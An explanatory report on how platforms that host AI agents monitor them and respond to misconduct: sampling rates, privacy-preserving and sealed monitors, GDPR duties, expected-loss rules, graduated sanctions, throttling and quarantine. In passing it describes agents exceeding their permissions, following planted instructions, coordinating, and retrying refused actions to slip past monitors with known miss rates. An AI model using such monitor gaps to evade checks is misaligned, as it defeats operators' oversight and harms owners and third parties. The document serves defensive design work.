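The deterrence result fails for bugs, because a faulty program does not weigh gains and penalties. It also fails for a hijacked agent, because the attacker gets the gain while the penalty falls on the innocent owner. If the operator checks 5% of actions at random, a single irreversible action, such as deleting a database, has a 95% chance of going unchecked, and a later penalty does not restore the data. The operator should therefore check every irreversible action before it runs. Random checks can still reveal a recurring bug, though perhaps only after it has done most of its damage.

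Checking 5% of actions on the invented platform means opening 50,000 a day, of which an average of one every two days would be harmful. It also intrudes on nearly every agent, since one that takes 100 actions a day has a 99.4% chance of having at least one opened. The operator could instead pick 5% of agents each day and read everything they do. This would show whole sequences of actions and open each agent's records only about once every 20 days. However, an agent that misbehaves 20 times in a single day would have only a 5% chance of being caught.

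### When monitoring uses up the shared resource

Checks take processor time and money from the platform they protect. In *Provision and Appropriation of Common-Pool Resources without Full Disclosure* (2012), Pitt and Schaumeier simulated agents that contribute to a common pool, draw from it, and may report dishonestly. Monitoring can expose agents that take too much, but it draws on the same pool, so constant checking leaves less for everyone and can deplete the pool.

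In *Evaluating the Cost of Enforcement by Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), Balke, De Vos and Padget simulated a network of mobile phones that share downloaded data with one another. A selfish user does best by receiving data and sending none, so enforcement agents look for such users and punish them. When the simulation included the cost of enforcement, less enforcement could leave the system better off overall, depending on how high that cost was. Both studies use simplified agents, so they support the general point but cannot be used to determine how often a hosting platform should check its agents.

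An invented calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hours of computing a day and misbehaving agents waste 100 of them when nobody checks. Checking all actions would take 200 hours, in line with OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead, and each additional 10% of actions checked halves the waste. If the operator checks *c* per cent of actions, the total loss in hours is

*L*(*c*) = 100 × 2^(−*c*/10) + 2*c*

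The loss is lowest, at about 65 hours, when the operator checks about 18% of actions. If the operator checks 50%, the loss is about 103 hours, slightly more than with no checks. The best rate depends on how quickly misconduct falls as checks increase, which an operator would have to measure on its own platform. The best rate would be higher if misconduct harmed outsiders as well as wasting computing time.

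### Summaries over many sessions

Some methods let software read content while people see only a limited result. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) is an early example. A small model writes a short description of each conversation and tries to leave out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and another model grades these summaries for privacy.

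Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reported a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported an Insights analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. An operator can learn from such a figure how common a problem is, but not which accounts to investigate. A system that discards groups of fewer than 50 would also not summarise those five conversations.

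The summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on real conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The test simulated an outsider who could add conversations to the system and read its published summaries. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, this outsider could recover the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers were almost always correct. The model that grades summaries for privacy failed to detect major leaks.

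The risk in normal use is probably lower than 65%. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the system analysed more of them at once, for example 100,000, and Anthropic has questioned how feasible the attack is. It also commissioned an outside audit, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not cover people who plant conversations to expose somebody else. A hosting platform has to consider such people, because hostile owners can run agents there and produce as much text as they can pay for. The 2024 paper had already warned that its safeguards could fail together, as two monitors do when they share a weakness.

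Annamalai and colleagues name one system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees instead. The standard guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which Chan and colleagues also suggest for summary statistics. It requires that for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results *R*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*)

*M* is the method that produces the statistic, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is small, nobody can learn much about one person from the result, whatever else they know. To protect a count, the operator adds random noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the count.

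Differential privacy is much better at showing trends than at finding the agents responsible for a problem. If each owner can change a count by at most 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives a guarantee with ε = 1. Hiding all 100 actions that an owner's agent took in a day, at the same ε, requires a standard deviation of about 141, which would also hide forty duplicate orders.

### Monitors whose input the operator cannot read

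To act against a particular agent, the operator needs a monitor that examines individual records. The operator can run this monitor in a hardware-isolated machine, whose memory even the host cannot read. The machine first sends the agent's owner an attestation of the monitor's code. If the owner recognises the code, the owner releases the key to the agent's records. The monitor then decrypts the records, checks them for harm and sends out only a short alert.

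Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy and let outsiders check those guarantees. He also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each new version of the monitor has a different hash, so the owner has to approve it again. The owner must inspect the code to judge it fully, but a hostile owner could use that inspection to learn what the monitor overlooks.

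In 2026, two AI companies introduced services that also let software read records across sessions without giving the companies' own staff access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI showed to early customers in August. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company receives only a narrowly defined signal about the type of activity. OpenAI can use the signal when deciding whether to act against a customer, who can appeal by sharing relevant details from its own records.

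Anthropic released a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November. Customers must still keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, but can keep them in their own cloud storage under their own keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. Alerts go to both the customer, who can look up the conversations, and Anthropic, which cannot read them.

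Sending alerts to the owner makes sense when someone has stolen the owner's credential or an agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the owner wants to know and its staff may legally read the documents. Help Net Security observes that the owner must also have staff to review the alerts, which is easier for a bank than for a student with one agent. If the owner is hostile, the alert warns the suspect, and an owner who controls the storage may be able to delete the evidence. An operator that hosts strangers' agents should therefore receive its own alerts and keep enough metadata to act on them.

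A narrow signal also leaves the operator with little basis for judging an appeal. If an alert contains only the label "suspected payment fraud", the operator must rely on the records the owner chooses to share. The operator could let an independent reviewer open the sealed records when the owner disputes an alert. This would protect owners from mistaken monitors without giving the operator's own staff access to the records.

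### Short retention and records of access

Simpler measures can protect content that the operator does hold. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, allows employees to open a conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers uses tools that prevent copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless it is needed for a safety investigation or a legal duty.

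Such a log can deter a curious employee, but only if somebody reads it. It does nothing against a thief who copies the store without using the reviewers' tools. The customer is often the best person to check the log, and Anthropic lets eligible organisations see their own access log.

Exceptions to a stated retention period matter as much as the period itself. OpenAI may keep images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention, so that people can review and report them. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that Google's option without logging still kept logs for 72 hours. An operator should therefore tell owners what it keeps under each exception and for how long.

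Deletion can conflict with a tamper-proof audit log. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock so that earlier log entries remain intact even if an attacker takes over the machine that writes them. If those entries contained personal messages, the operator could not easily delete them on schedule. The operator can instead keep the messages in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the permanent log. Someone who later produces a message can prove it is genuine, and after the operator deletes the message, the log does not reveal what it contained. For short or predictable messages, the operator should add a secret random value before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess the text and compare the hashes.

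### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. Chan and colleagues note that agent logs may fall under it, for instance when an agent can read files that contain personal information. The GDPR does not protect a company's price ceiling as such, so owners have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect it.

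The GDPR does not forbid monitoring, but its data minimisation principle in Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The operator therefore has to define the purpose first. "Detecting payment fraud by agents" is specific enough to test whether a given field helps, whereas "improving our services" could justify collecting almost anything. To be adequate, the records must also contain enough detail to reveal fraud, since otherwise the operator would be collecting personal data to no purpose.

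The operator also needs a legal basis, and the most likely one for security monitoring is legitimate interests, under Article 6. The operator must have a real interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. If the operator could catch duplicate orders about as well from metadata as from full messages, reading the messages is not necessary for that purpose. An owner's agreement does not cover a supplier's clerk, who has not agreed to anything. Health information and other sensitive categories need a further justification under Article 9.

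Other duties follow from the same regulation:

- The operator may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so an operator that chooses 30 must be able to explain why seven would not do.
- It must not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, such as selling market research about what agents buy.
- It must tell people about the monitoring. If it cannot reach third parties without disproportionate effort, it must still take suitable measures, such as publishing the information.
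- It must protect the records, build data protection into the system's design and assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to endanger people's rights.
- People can ask for a copy of their data and can object to monitoring that relies on legitimate interests.

Removing names does not usually take a record outside the GDPR, because an account number or an unusual combination of facts can still identify someone. Summaries fall outside the GDPR only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person from them, which is harder to assume given the results from Annamalai and colleagues.

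For the purchasing agent, the operator could keep counts and metadata for 30 days and sealed content for seven, but keep the content of a disputed order until somebody resolves the dispute. It could check every payment before it goes out but only a random sample of price comparisons. If suppliers regularly complained after the operator had deleted the content, it would have reason to keep orders longer, but not the rest of the agent's correspondence.

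## Choosing a response in proportion to the evidence and the harm

Suppose a monitor flags the purchasing agent for sending one supplier several identical orders. The operator doesn't yet know whether the agent is at fault. If it is, the cause could be a bug, a hostile owner, a planted instruction or a shortcut the agent took on its own. The agent keeps running while the operator investigates, so the operator has to choose a response before the investigation is finished. A weak response may let the harm continue, and a harsh one may hurt an owner who did nothing wrong.

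### The range of responses

The operator has eight main responses, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | Effect on the agent | What the operator can't undo | Cause it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | None, but the owner learns of the problem | The owner's knowledge | A bug |
| Throttle | Works more slowly | Missed deadlines | A runaway loop |
| Cut permissions | Loses some kinds of action | Delays to work that needs them | A step the owner never meant to allow |
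| Quarantine | Continues in a stricter sandbox | Delays and broken connections | A suspected hijack |
| Suspend | Stops, but keeps its files and state | Offers and logins that expire | An unknown cause, when any further step could do harm |
| Migrate | Continues on another machine | A short interruption | A faulty or crowded machine |
| Terminate | Ends and loses its credentials | Loss of unsaved work | A confirmed hijack |
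| Bar the owner | Ends, along with the owner's other agents | Lost business | A hostile owner |

A mild response can be hard to reverse. The operator can't take back a warning, and a hostile owner who receives one may delete evidence or act faster. Suspension is more severe because it stops all of an agent's work, but an innocent owner may lose only an hour if the agent can resume where it stopped.

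The harm a response causes also depends on what the agent is doing. Suspending an agent that sorts files overnight causes almost no harm, but suspending one halfway through a payment may leave its owner charged for an order the supplier never received.

Migration suits an agent that has done nothing wrong but needs more memory than its machine can spare. It is not really a sanction, because moving a hostile agent only exposes the agents on another machine to it.

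### The expected-loss rule

The operator can compare responses by estimating two costs for each. *D* is the damage that will still occur if the agent is at fault, and *C* is the cost of the response if it is not. If *q* is the probability that the agent is at fault, the expected loss is

*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × *C*

The operator chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. The table uses invented costs for four responses.

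| Response | *D* | *C* | Loss at *q* = 0.5% | At 5% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | **5** | 50 | 500 | 900 |
| Throttle | 400 | 5 | 7 | **25** | 203 | 361 |
| Quarantine | 80 | 40 | 40 | 42 | **60** | 76 |
| Terminate | 10 | 300 | 299 | 286 | 155 | **39** |

Doing nothing is best until *q* reaches about 0.8%. Throttling is best from there to about 10%, quarantine up to about 79%, and termination above that. To find these thresholds, suppose a harsher response costs an innocent owner *c* more and prevents *d* more damage by a faulty agent. It is worth choosing when

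*q* > *c*/(*c* + *d*)

Quarantine, for example, costs an innocent owner 35 more than throttling and prevents 320 more damage, so the threshold is 35/355, or 9.9%.

With these figures, most alerts justify only a mild response. In the earlier base-rate example, 0.94% of the monitor's alerts were true, which is barely enough to justify throttling. About 47% of the alerts that also passed a second check were true, which is enough for quarantine. To justify termination, the operator would need further evidence that is about four times as likely if the agent is at fault as if it is not. A supplier's complaint that nobody had paid it might be enough.

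Greater potential damage justifies acting on weaker evidence. If every *D* were ten times as large, the thresholds would fall to about 0.08%, 1.1% and 27%.

The best response also depends on the kind of harm. Throttling limits a flood of requests but does little about a single fraudulent payment. If throttling left the full damage of 1,000, it would never be the best choice, and the operator should switch directly from doing nothing to quarantine when *q* reaches about 4%.

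The estimates will be rough, but large errors in them may not change which response is best. When *q* is 50%, quarantine is still the best of the four even if the loss it causes an innocent owner is 200 instead of 40. Near a threshold, a wrong choice does little extra harm because the two responses have almost the same expected loss.

Leaving the owner's losses out of *C* is a more serious mistake. Losing a student's account costs the operator almost nothing, so an operator that counted only its own losses would terminate small customers' agents too readily.

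The rule also treats all faults alike, whatever their cause. Terminating an agent may end the damage from a bug, but a hostile owner can start another agent. An operator with enough evidence can estimate the probability of each cause and the damage that would remain in that case, multiply the two, and add up the results.

### An early version from intrusion detection

*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2000) applies similar reasoning to attacks on computer networks. It gives each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost. The system responds if the damage cost is at least as great as the response cost, and otherwise only logs the attack. Gaining full control of a machine has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, so the system responds. A scan for weaknesses has a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 or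 7, so the system only logs it.

They tested the idea on data from a simulated military network. Never responding would have cost 38,256 units, while perfect detection with the best choice of response would have cost 24,046. Six detection models achieved 71% to 79% of the possible saving when they responded to every attack they detected, and 88% to 96% when they responded only to attacks worth the cost of responding.

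Lee and colleagues make several assumptions that operators of a hosting platform can't rely on. Their system decides whether to respond by comparing costs as if every alert were true. They count the cost of false alarms when they evaluate the system, but the decision itself doesn't account for the probability of one. That would be a serious omission on a platform where fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. They also assume that a correct response prevents all the damage, although they acknowledge that some may occur before the response takes effect.

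The cost figures are judgements on a relative scale. Lee and colleagues warn that trying to express every factor in money usually gives misleading results. They suggest first deciding that scans deserve no response, then setting the response cost high enough to produce that decision. This is a reasonable way to make a policy consistent, but numbers chosen this way are not evidence that the policy is right.

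### The case for graduated sanctions

The expected-loss rule applies to one decision at a time, but an operator usually deals with the same owners for months, and its response can change what they do later. Graduated sanctions start mild and become harsher with each further violation.

Much of the case for graduated sanctions comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In 1990, she published a study of communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan, the United States and elsewhere that managed shared resources without private ownership or central control. She identified eight principles common to the arrangements that lasted. One was a flexible scale of sanctions for people who broke the rules. Others were monitoring by people accountable to the users, and quick, cheap ways to resolve disputes.

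Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis turned six of the principles into formal rules for software agents in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (December 2012). When a monitor reports an agent for taking more than its share, the agent's offence count rises by one and an agent in charge may sanction it. In their simulations, an agent loses the right to request resources for five time steps after its first offence, ten after its second and 15 after its third. After a fourth offence, it is permanently excluded. An agent can appeal, and a successful appeal removes both the sanction and the offence.

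Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members sharing a resource pool that refilled at varying rates. Half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and some members took the wrong amount by accident. Twenty outsiders could also take from the pool. The researchers ran 100 trials with each set of rules.

| Rules | Outcome | Total resources the agents obtained, in thousands |
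|---|---|---|
| No monitoring of members | Four fifths of the groups ran out before step 140 | 765 |
| Monitoring, with exclusion for a first offence | Very few groups ran out, but they excluded far more than 50 members | 1,000 |
| The same monitoring, with graduated sanctions | No group ran out, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Graduated sanctions and appeals | Very few groups ran out, and even more members stayed | 1,581 |

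The theoretical maximum was 2,002. Graduated sanctions raised the total by 54% over immediate exclusion, mainly by keeping members who had made mistakes or later complied. Appeals added only 3% and let some deliberate offenders escape their sanctions, which made those agents less likely to reform.

These results assume that agents can change their behaviour after a sanction. A language-model agent that keeps no memory between tasks does not learn from earlier penalties. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) addresses this problem in a proposed protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Its sanctions rise from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. They can deter agents and owners who respond to penalties. For agents without memory, or with owners who don't reply, they only contain the damage, for example by slowing harmful behaviour. The protocol also lets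 agents and owners look up the rules and an agent's current sanctions.

A mild first response can also help the operator learn the cause. Suppose 10% of the owners whose agents trigger a certain alert are hostile. After a warning, 90% of the honest owners fix the problem within a day, but only 20% of the hostile ones stop. If the behaviour continues after a day, the probability that the owner is hostile rises from 10% to 47%. The operator then has good reason to respond more harshly, even though the second violation looks just like the first.

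Graduated sanctions remain underdeveloped in practice. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collective governance for shared AI resources, identifies them as the least developed of the principles it examines. The first item on its research agenda is enforcement with options between full access and exclusion.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it afterwards

Research on multi-agent systems distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from sanctioning, which penalises it afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Grossi and colleagues. Withholding a payment credential from an agent is regimentation, because the agent can't pay without it. Lowering the agent's trust level after a false order is a sanction.

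A hosting platform can prevent more violations than most of the communities Ostrom studied. A farmer with access to a shared canal can take too much water, so the community needs penalties. An operator controls its agents' network connections and credentials, so it can block many forbidden actions. This weakens the analogy with shared resources, since the operator needs sanctions only for the harm it can't block in advance.

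Prevention requires a rule that recognises a violation before it happens, but some violations, such as a false order that nobody will pay for, become apparent only later. A rule strict enough to stop every false order would probably also stop many honest ones. Sanctions let the operator allow uncertain actions and respond once it knows more, but they deter only those agents' owners who have something to lose and can't return under another name.

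Qin and colleagues provide some evidence for combining prevention with a later response. They built a control layer for robots and tested it in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other methods that checked actions in advance did equally well. When conditions changed during an action, the layer detected 61.3% of the resulting violations, and the share of cases in which unsafe execution continued fell from 100% to 22.2%. The other methods detected none of these violations. That follows from their design, since they don't monitor an action after approving it, but it still shows why an operator shouldn't rely on approval alone.

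### When climbing step by step is too slow

Using graduated sanctions assumes that the operator can safely wait to see whether a mild response works. Suppose an agent is copying customer records to an outside address at five records a second. The operator warns its owner and waits ten minutes, then throttles the agent to a tenth of its speed and waits another ten minutes before quarantining it. By then, the agent has copied 3,300 more records, and no later penalty can make them private again. Immediate quarantine would have prevented nearly all of this copying.

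Sharma and colleagues' trust scheme for telecom tools does not allow skipped steps, so that people have time to intervene. Unless the operator changes the policy, moving a tool from full trust to revocation takes at least 28 hours. As the scheme is written, even an operator who decides to revoke a restricted tool must wait until it has been restricted for four hours.

This makes the response slowest for the tools with the best records. A good record is a reason to doubt a first alarm, but a trusted tool may also be able to do more damage. The delay makes more sense where wrongly cutting off a tool would disrupt a network and staff can reverse bad settings. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the operator traces 847 changes that a faulty tool made over 72 hours and reverses the most important ones first, but an operator can't reverse a data leak this way.

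CrowdStrike takes the opposite approach with its AI Kill Switch, which lets a security team terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Both companies sell security products, and neither presents data on how often immediate termination prevents harm or stops a harmless agent.

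Japan's AI Safety Institute reports in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) that a NIST cybersecurity profile for AI calls for suspending the autonomy of compromised AI systems. This need not mean shutting the system down, since an agent could still work if a person approved each step.

An operator can act quickly without starting with the harshest response. Suspending an agent and preserving its state prevents further steps and lets an innocent owner resume work later. This gives people time to investigate, as the telecom scheme intends, without leaving a dangerous agent running for a day. The operator should skip the milder steps when they would allow too much damage, and escalate gradually when the harm is slow or reversible.

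### When a person must decide

A person's review is most valuable when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a reviewer always finds out whether the agent is at fault, and the agent can do no harm during the review. With the costs in the earlier table, the review would reduce the expected loss by these amounts:

| Probability of fault | Lowest expected loss without review | Expected loss after review | Value of the review |
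|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 5.0 | 55.0 |
| 79% | 70.9 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
| 99% | 12.9 | 9.9 | 3.0 |

If a review counts as a loss of 20 in the same units, it is worthwhile at 50% and 79%, but not at 1% or 99%. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true value of a review is lower.

Penalties that could ruin an owner need a person's review even when the evidence is strong. If wrongly barring an owner does 10,000 of harm, a 1% chance of a mistake means an expected harm of 100, five times the cost of the review. Software can suspend the owner's agents while a person decides whether to bar the owner.

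The reviewer also needs the authority to accept the consequences. Saul (2025), who heads Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that containment can do more damage than the attacker. He advises organisations to list the business cost of each option beforehand and to decide who may accept it.

#### Speed and default decisions

When an agent could do damage before a person can decide how to respond, the operator needs software to impose a reversible hold and a person to confirm or lift it.

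The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the hold in time. Lifting it automatically would let an attacker escape review by acting when reviewers are busy, but leaving it in place could restrict an innocent owner permanently. One solution is to restore harmless functions after a deadline but keep payments and deletions blocked until somebody reviews the case. *Deliberative Curation* also opposes indefinite quarantine, because it would waste reviewers' time on agents that remain broken.

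#### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve more actions can make each approval less careful, as it seems to have done for the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in incident response, where a team with too many reports may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks. They also note that attackers can deliberately overload a detection system before their main attack.

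The operator can reduce this burden by asking for one decision per incident instead of one per action. If the purchasing agent tries to send the same order forty times, a reviewer should see a single case with forty attempts. The operator can also track how often reviewers approve requests. A reviewer who approves 97% of them may be right almost every time or may have stopped reading, so the operator should plant test cases among the requests to tell the difference.

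#### Repeated refusals

An agent that keeps trying after a refusal deserves a stronger response, because each attempt is another chance to get past the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's auto mode did in Anthropic's test on real overreaching actions. If its errors are independent, an agent that attempts ten harmful actions has an 84% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending the agent after three refusals in a row lowers this to about 43%.

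The same rule can suspend harmless agents. With auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, the invented platform would wrongly refuse about 4,000 actions a day. If these errors were independent, a harmless agent would get three in a row only about once every 16 days across the platform. But an agent often repeats a refused request unchanged and gets the same answer. If a quarter of the wrongly refused agents repeated the request twice, the platform would wrongly suspend agents about 1,000 times a day.

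The operator should count identical retries as one refusal and tell the agent not to repeat the request. Different attempts to reach the same forbidden goal are better evidence of a problem than identical retries. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol (ACP) does not make this distinction in its main experiment, where three denials of otherwise valid transfers were enough to block all further requests.

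### Stopping no more than necessary

An operator that is right to intervene but can't tell which part of an agent has failed may shut down the whole agent, or every agent that uses the same service. The AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may resort to such excessive suspensions when they can't see why an AI system behaved as it did. Its framework therefore assesses observability (how well people can see what a system is doing) and controllability (how precisely they can limit it).

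The institute recommends containing a problem in the smallest possible unit. For an agent, this might mean blocking one outside service, one module or changes to its memory. In one of the institute's hypothetical examples, a planning agent reads a report with a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment. The ideal system blocks that shipment and lets the company's other operations continue.

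The framework gives this choice to an "AI as an Incident Judge", which uses records of the system's components and past incidents to infer the cause and select the narrowest effective response. A separate runtime carries out the response using a list of prepared measures. The framework is conceptual and includes no tests of how often such a judge would be right. A language model in this role might misread the evidence or follow the same planted instruction as the agent it is judging.

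A narrow response is risky because the operator may target the wrong part. Suppose blocking one service causes an innocent owner a loss of 5. Blocking the service that is the source of the problem reduces the damage from 1,000 to 80, but blocking the wrong one leaves it at 1,000. When the agent has a 50% chance of being at fault, blocking a service is better than quarantine only if the operator is more than 96% sure it has found the right one. At a 5% chance of fault, blocking is better than throttling if the operator is more than 65% sure.

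Strong evidence of serious harm can justify a broad response at first, even if a narrow one later turns out to have been enough. The operator can then restore functions as it rules them out as the cause. When the evidence is weak, the operator should start with the narrow response.

### Responding to groups of agents

A response that fits one agent may do little against a coordinated group. Suppose forty agents each order part of a small supplier's stock. If they are working together, the supplier will lose 1,000. Quarantining one agent prevents only 25 of this loss and costs 40 if the agent is innocent, so it is worth doing only if the probability of coordination exceeds about 62%. An operator that considers each agent separately will probably do nothing.

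The operator can do better by acting on what the agents share. Holding new orders until the supplier confirms them might leave damage of 100 if the agents are coordinating and cost 50 if the orders are honest. This is worthwhile once the probability of coordination exceeds about 5%. It also spares forty honest owners whose agents have simply found the same sale. In other cases, the operator could block a web page that contains a planted instruction, freeze a shared payment card or close a message channel.

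Looking at events one by one can hide how serious an attack is, even when there is only one attacker. Lee and colleagues treat a scan, a break-in and the takeover of a machine as three separate attacks. Their system would ignore the scan because its own damage is only 2, although it may be the first step towards damage of 100. They leave the costs of such sequences to future work.

Graduated sanctions have the same weakness if each agent has its own record. Under the scale that Pitt and colleagues simulated, an owner with forty agents could commit 120 offences before the system permanently excluded any of them. Counting offences by owner fixes this when the operator knows the agents belong together. When the operator only suspects it, it can limit activity on their shared target while it looks for a common owner, payment card or set of instructions.

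If the operator decides to stop a group, it should stop all the members at the same time. Stopping them one by one could warn the others and give them time to move credentials or continue the task elsewhere. But stopping them all together also makes a mistake more harmful, so the operator should use suspension, which it can reverse, until it has checked each agent's part in the group.

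## Carrying out a response: throttling, sandboxing, migration and termination

The platform has to carry out the operator's chosen response while the agent is still running, and any response can fail partway. A throttled agent may have another route that nobody slowed, a quarantined one may keep a connection it opened earlier, and a terminated one may restart on a schedule. The operator therefore needs to know exactly what each response changes and check that the change took effect.

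### Throttling

Anil Somayaji and Stephanie Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built a throttle called pH into the Linux kernel. It learned which system calls each program normally makes close together and treated unfamiliar combinations as anomalies. It then delayed each call by an amount that doubled with every recent anomaly:

delay = base delay × 2^*n*

Here *n* is the number of anomalies among the program's last 128 calls. With a base delay of 10 milliseconds, a program with one recent anomaly waits 20 milliseconds per call, too short to notice. With 10 anomalies it waits about 10 seconds, and with 15 about five and a half minutes. Many network connections time out during a delay that long, so pH can end an intrusion without anyone deciding to kill the program. A false alarm usually involves only a few anomalies, so it delays the program only briefly.

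An operator could apply the same formula to an agent's tool calls. It would suit cases where harm builds up over many unusual steps, provided the anomalies can be detected. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could disguise an intrusion as a sequence of calls that pH considered normal.

Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard took a simpler approach in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). His throttle doesn't need to learn what is normal for each program, because a computer in ordinary use mostly contacts addresses it has contacted recently, whereas a spreading virus contacts as many new ones as it can. The throttle immediately allows connections to the five most recent addresses. It queues all others and releases one per second. A version that Jamie Twycross and Williamson tested in 2003 stopped the program's network access when the queue reached 100.

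If a program tries *r* new addresses a second, the queue reaches 100 after about 100/(*r* − 1) seconds. At 400 a second, roughly the speed of the Nimda worm of 2001, that takes a quarter of a second. A purchasing agent that opens 20 new suppliers' sites at once would wait about 20 seconds for the last one. But a program that tries one new address a second never waits, and can reach 86,400 in a day.

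Google's CPI², which Xiao Zhang, Eric Tune and colleagues described in 2013, throttles programs that slow down others on the same machine. CPI stands for cycles per instruction, the number of processor cycles a program needs for each instruction. It rises when programs compete for the memory caches they share. CPI² compares each program's CPI with that of copies of the same program on other machines. If a program's CPI is more than two standard deviations above the average three times in five minutes, CPI² looks for the program that is slowing it down.

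It gives each neighbour a score over a period of about ten minutes. For each minute, *c* is the victim's CPI and *u* is the share of the neighbour's processor use during the period that fell in that minute. The score is the sum of

*u* × (1 − *T*/*c*) when *c* is above *T*, and *u* × (*c*/*T* − 1) when it is below

Suppose *T* is 1.2 and a neighbour did all its work in two of the ten minutes, half in each. If the victim's CPI was 2.4 in both of those minutes, the neighbour's score is 0.5. If the CPI was 0.9 in both, the score is −0.25. CPI² flags neighbours that score at least 0.35 as suspects. It can then limit the main suspect for five minutes to a tenth of a processor core, or to a hundredth if the suspect is lowest-priority work.

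Capping the suspect also helps check whether it caused the slowdown, since the score shows only that two things happened together. If the victim recovers, the suspect was probably the cause; otherwise, CPI² can try another suspect. Google can also stop a persistently disruptive job and restart it on another machine. CPI² automatically capped only batch jobs that slowed programs with users waiting, because an hour's delay matters less to a batch job.

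All three throttles predate language-model agents, and their results are weak evidence of how well they would work on such agents. Operators today mostly use simpler controls. Linux can cap the processor time of a group of programs, container systems such as Kubernetes use this feature, and gateways such as AWS's limit requests. With these controls, a person or a monitor decides which agents to slow.

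The effect of a throttle depends on which traffic the operator slows, as well as by how much. In the admission test, the purchasing agent placed duplicate orders when confirmations arrived late. Slowing all of its network traffic would delay confirmations again and could cause the duplicate orders that the throttle was meant to limit. The operator should delay new orders but let replies through at full speed.

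### Quarantine

Quarantine should cut the routes by which an agent could do harm and leave enough running for an innocent owner to lose little. For the purchasing agent, the operator could divide its functions like this:

| Function | During quarantine |
|---|---|
| Payments and orders | The enforcement point holds them for review |
| Supplier websites | The agent can read approved pages through a proxy that records everything |
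| Messages to other agents | The platform holds them in both directions |
| Child agents | The agent can't start any, and existing ones enter quarantine too |
| Shared files | The agent works on a private copy |
| Calls to its model | They continue, with closer monitoring |

The private copy matters because an agent can harm others through what it writes. If a hijacked agent saves a planted instruction in a shared folder, another agent may later read it. When quarantine ends, the operator can compare the copy with the original and accept only the changes that look safe.

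The platform also has to close connections that are already open. Many firewalls check a connection only when it starts, so a new rule may not affect open connections. Held orders need an expiry time, because the price may no longer be valid and the owner may have bought the goods elsewhere.

Microsoft's draft specification for its Agent Governance Toolkit sets a default quarantine of five minutes. For each quarantine, the platform records the agent, session, reason, start time and expiry time. Reasons include a sudden change in behaviour, an attempt to exceed the agent's ring, persistent rate-limit breaches and the failure of a connected agent. The draft does not list what a quarantined agent may still do.

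More seriously, according to a note in the draft, the reference implementation stores these records but "does not enforce quarantine restrictions at runtime". Microsoft calls this a known gap for future versions. An operator could therefore see an agent marked as quarantined while it kept placing orders. The draft dates from May 2026, so the installed version may differ. The operator can check by quarantining a test agent and having it attempt a forbidden connection.

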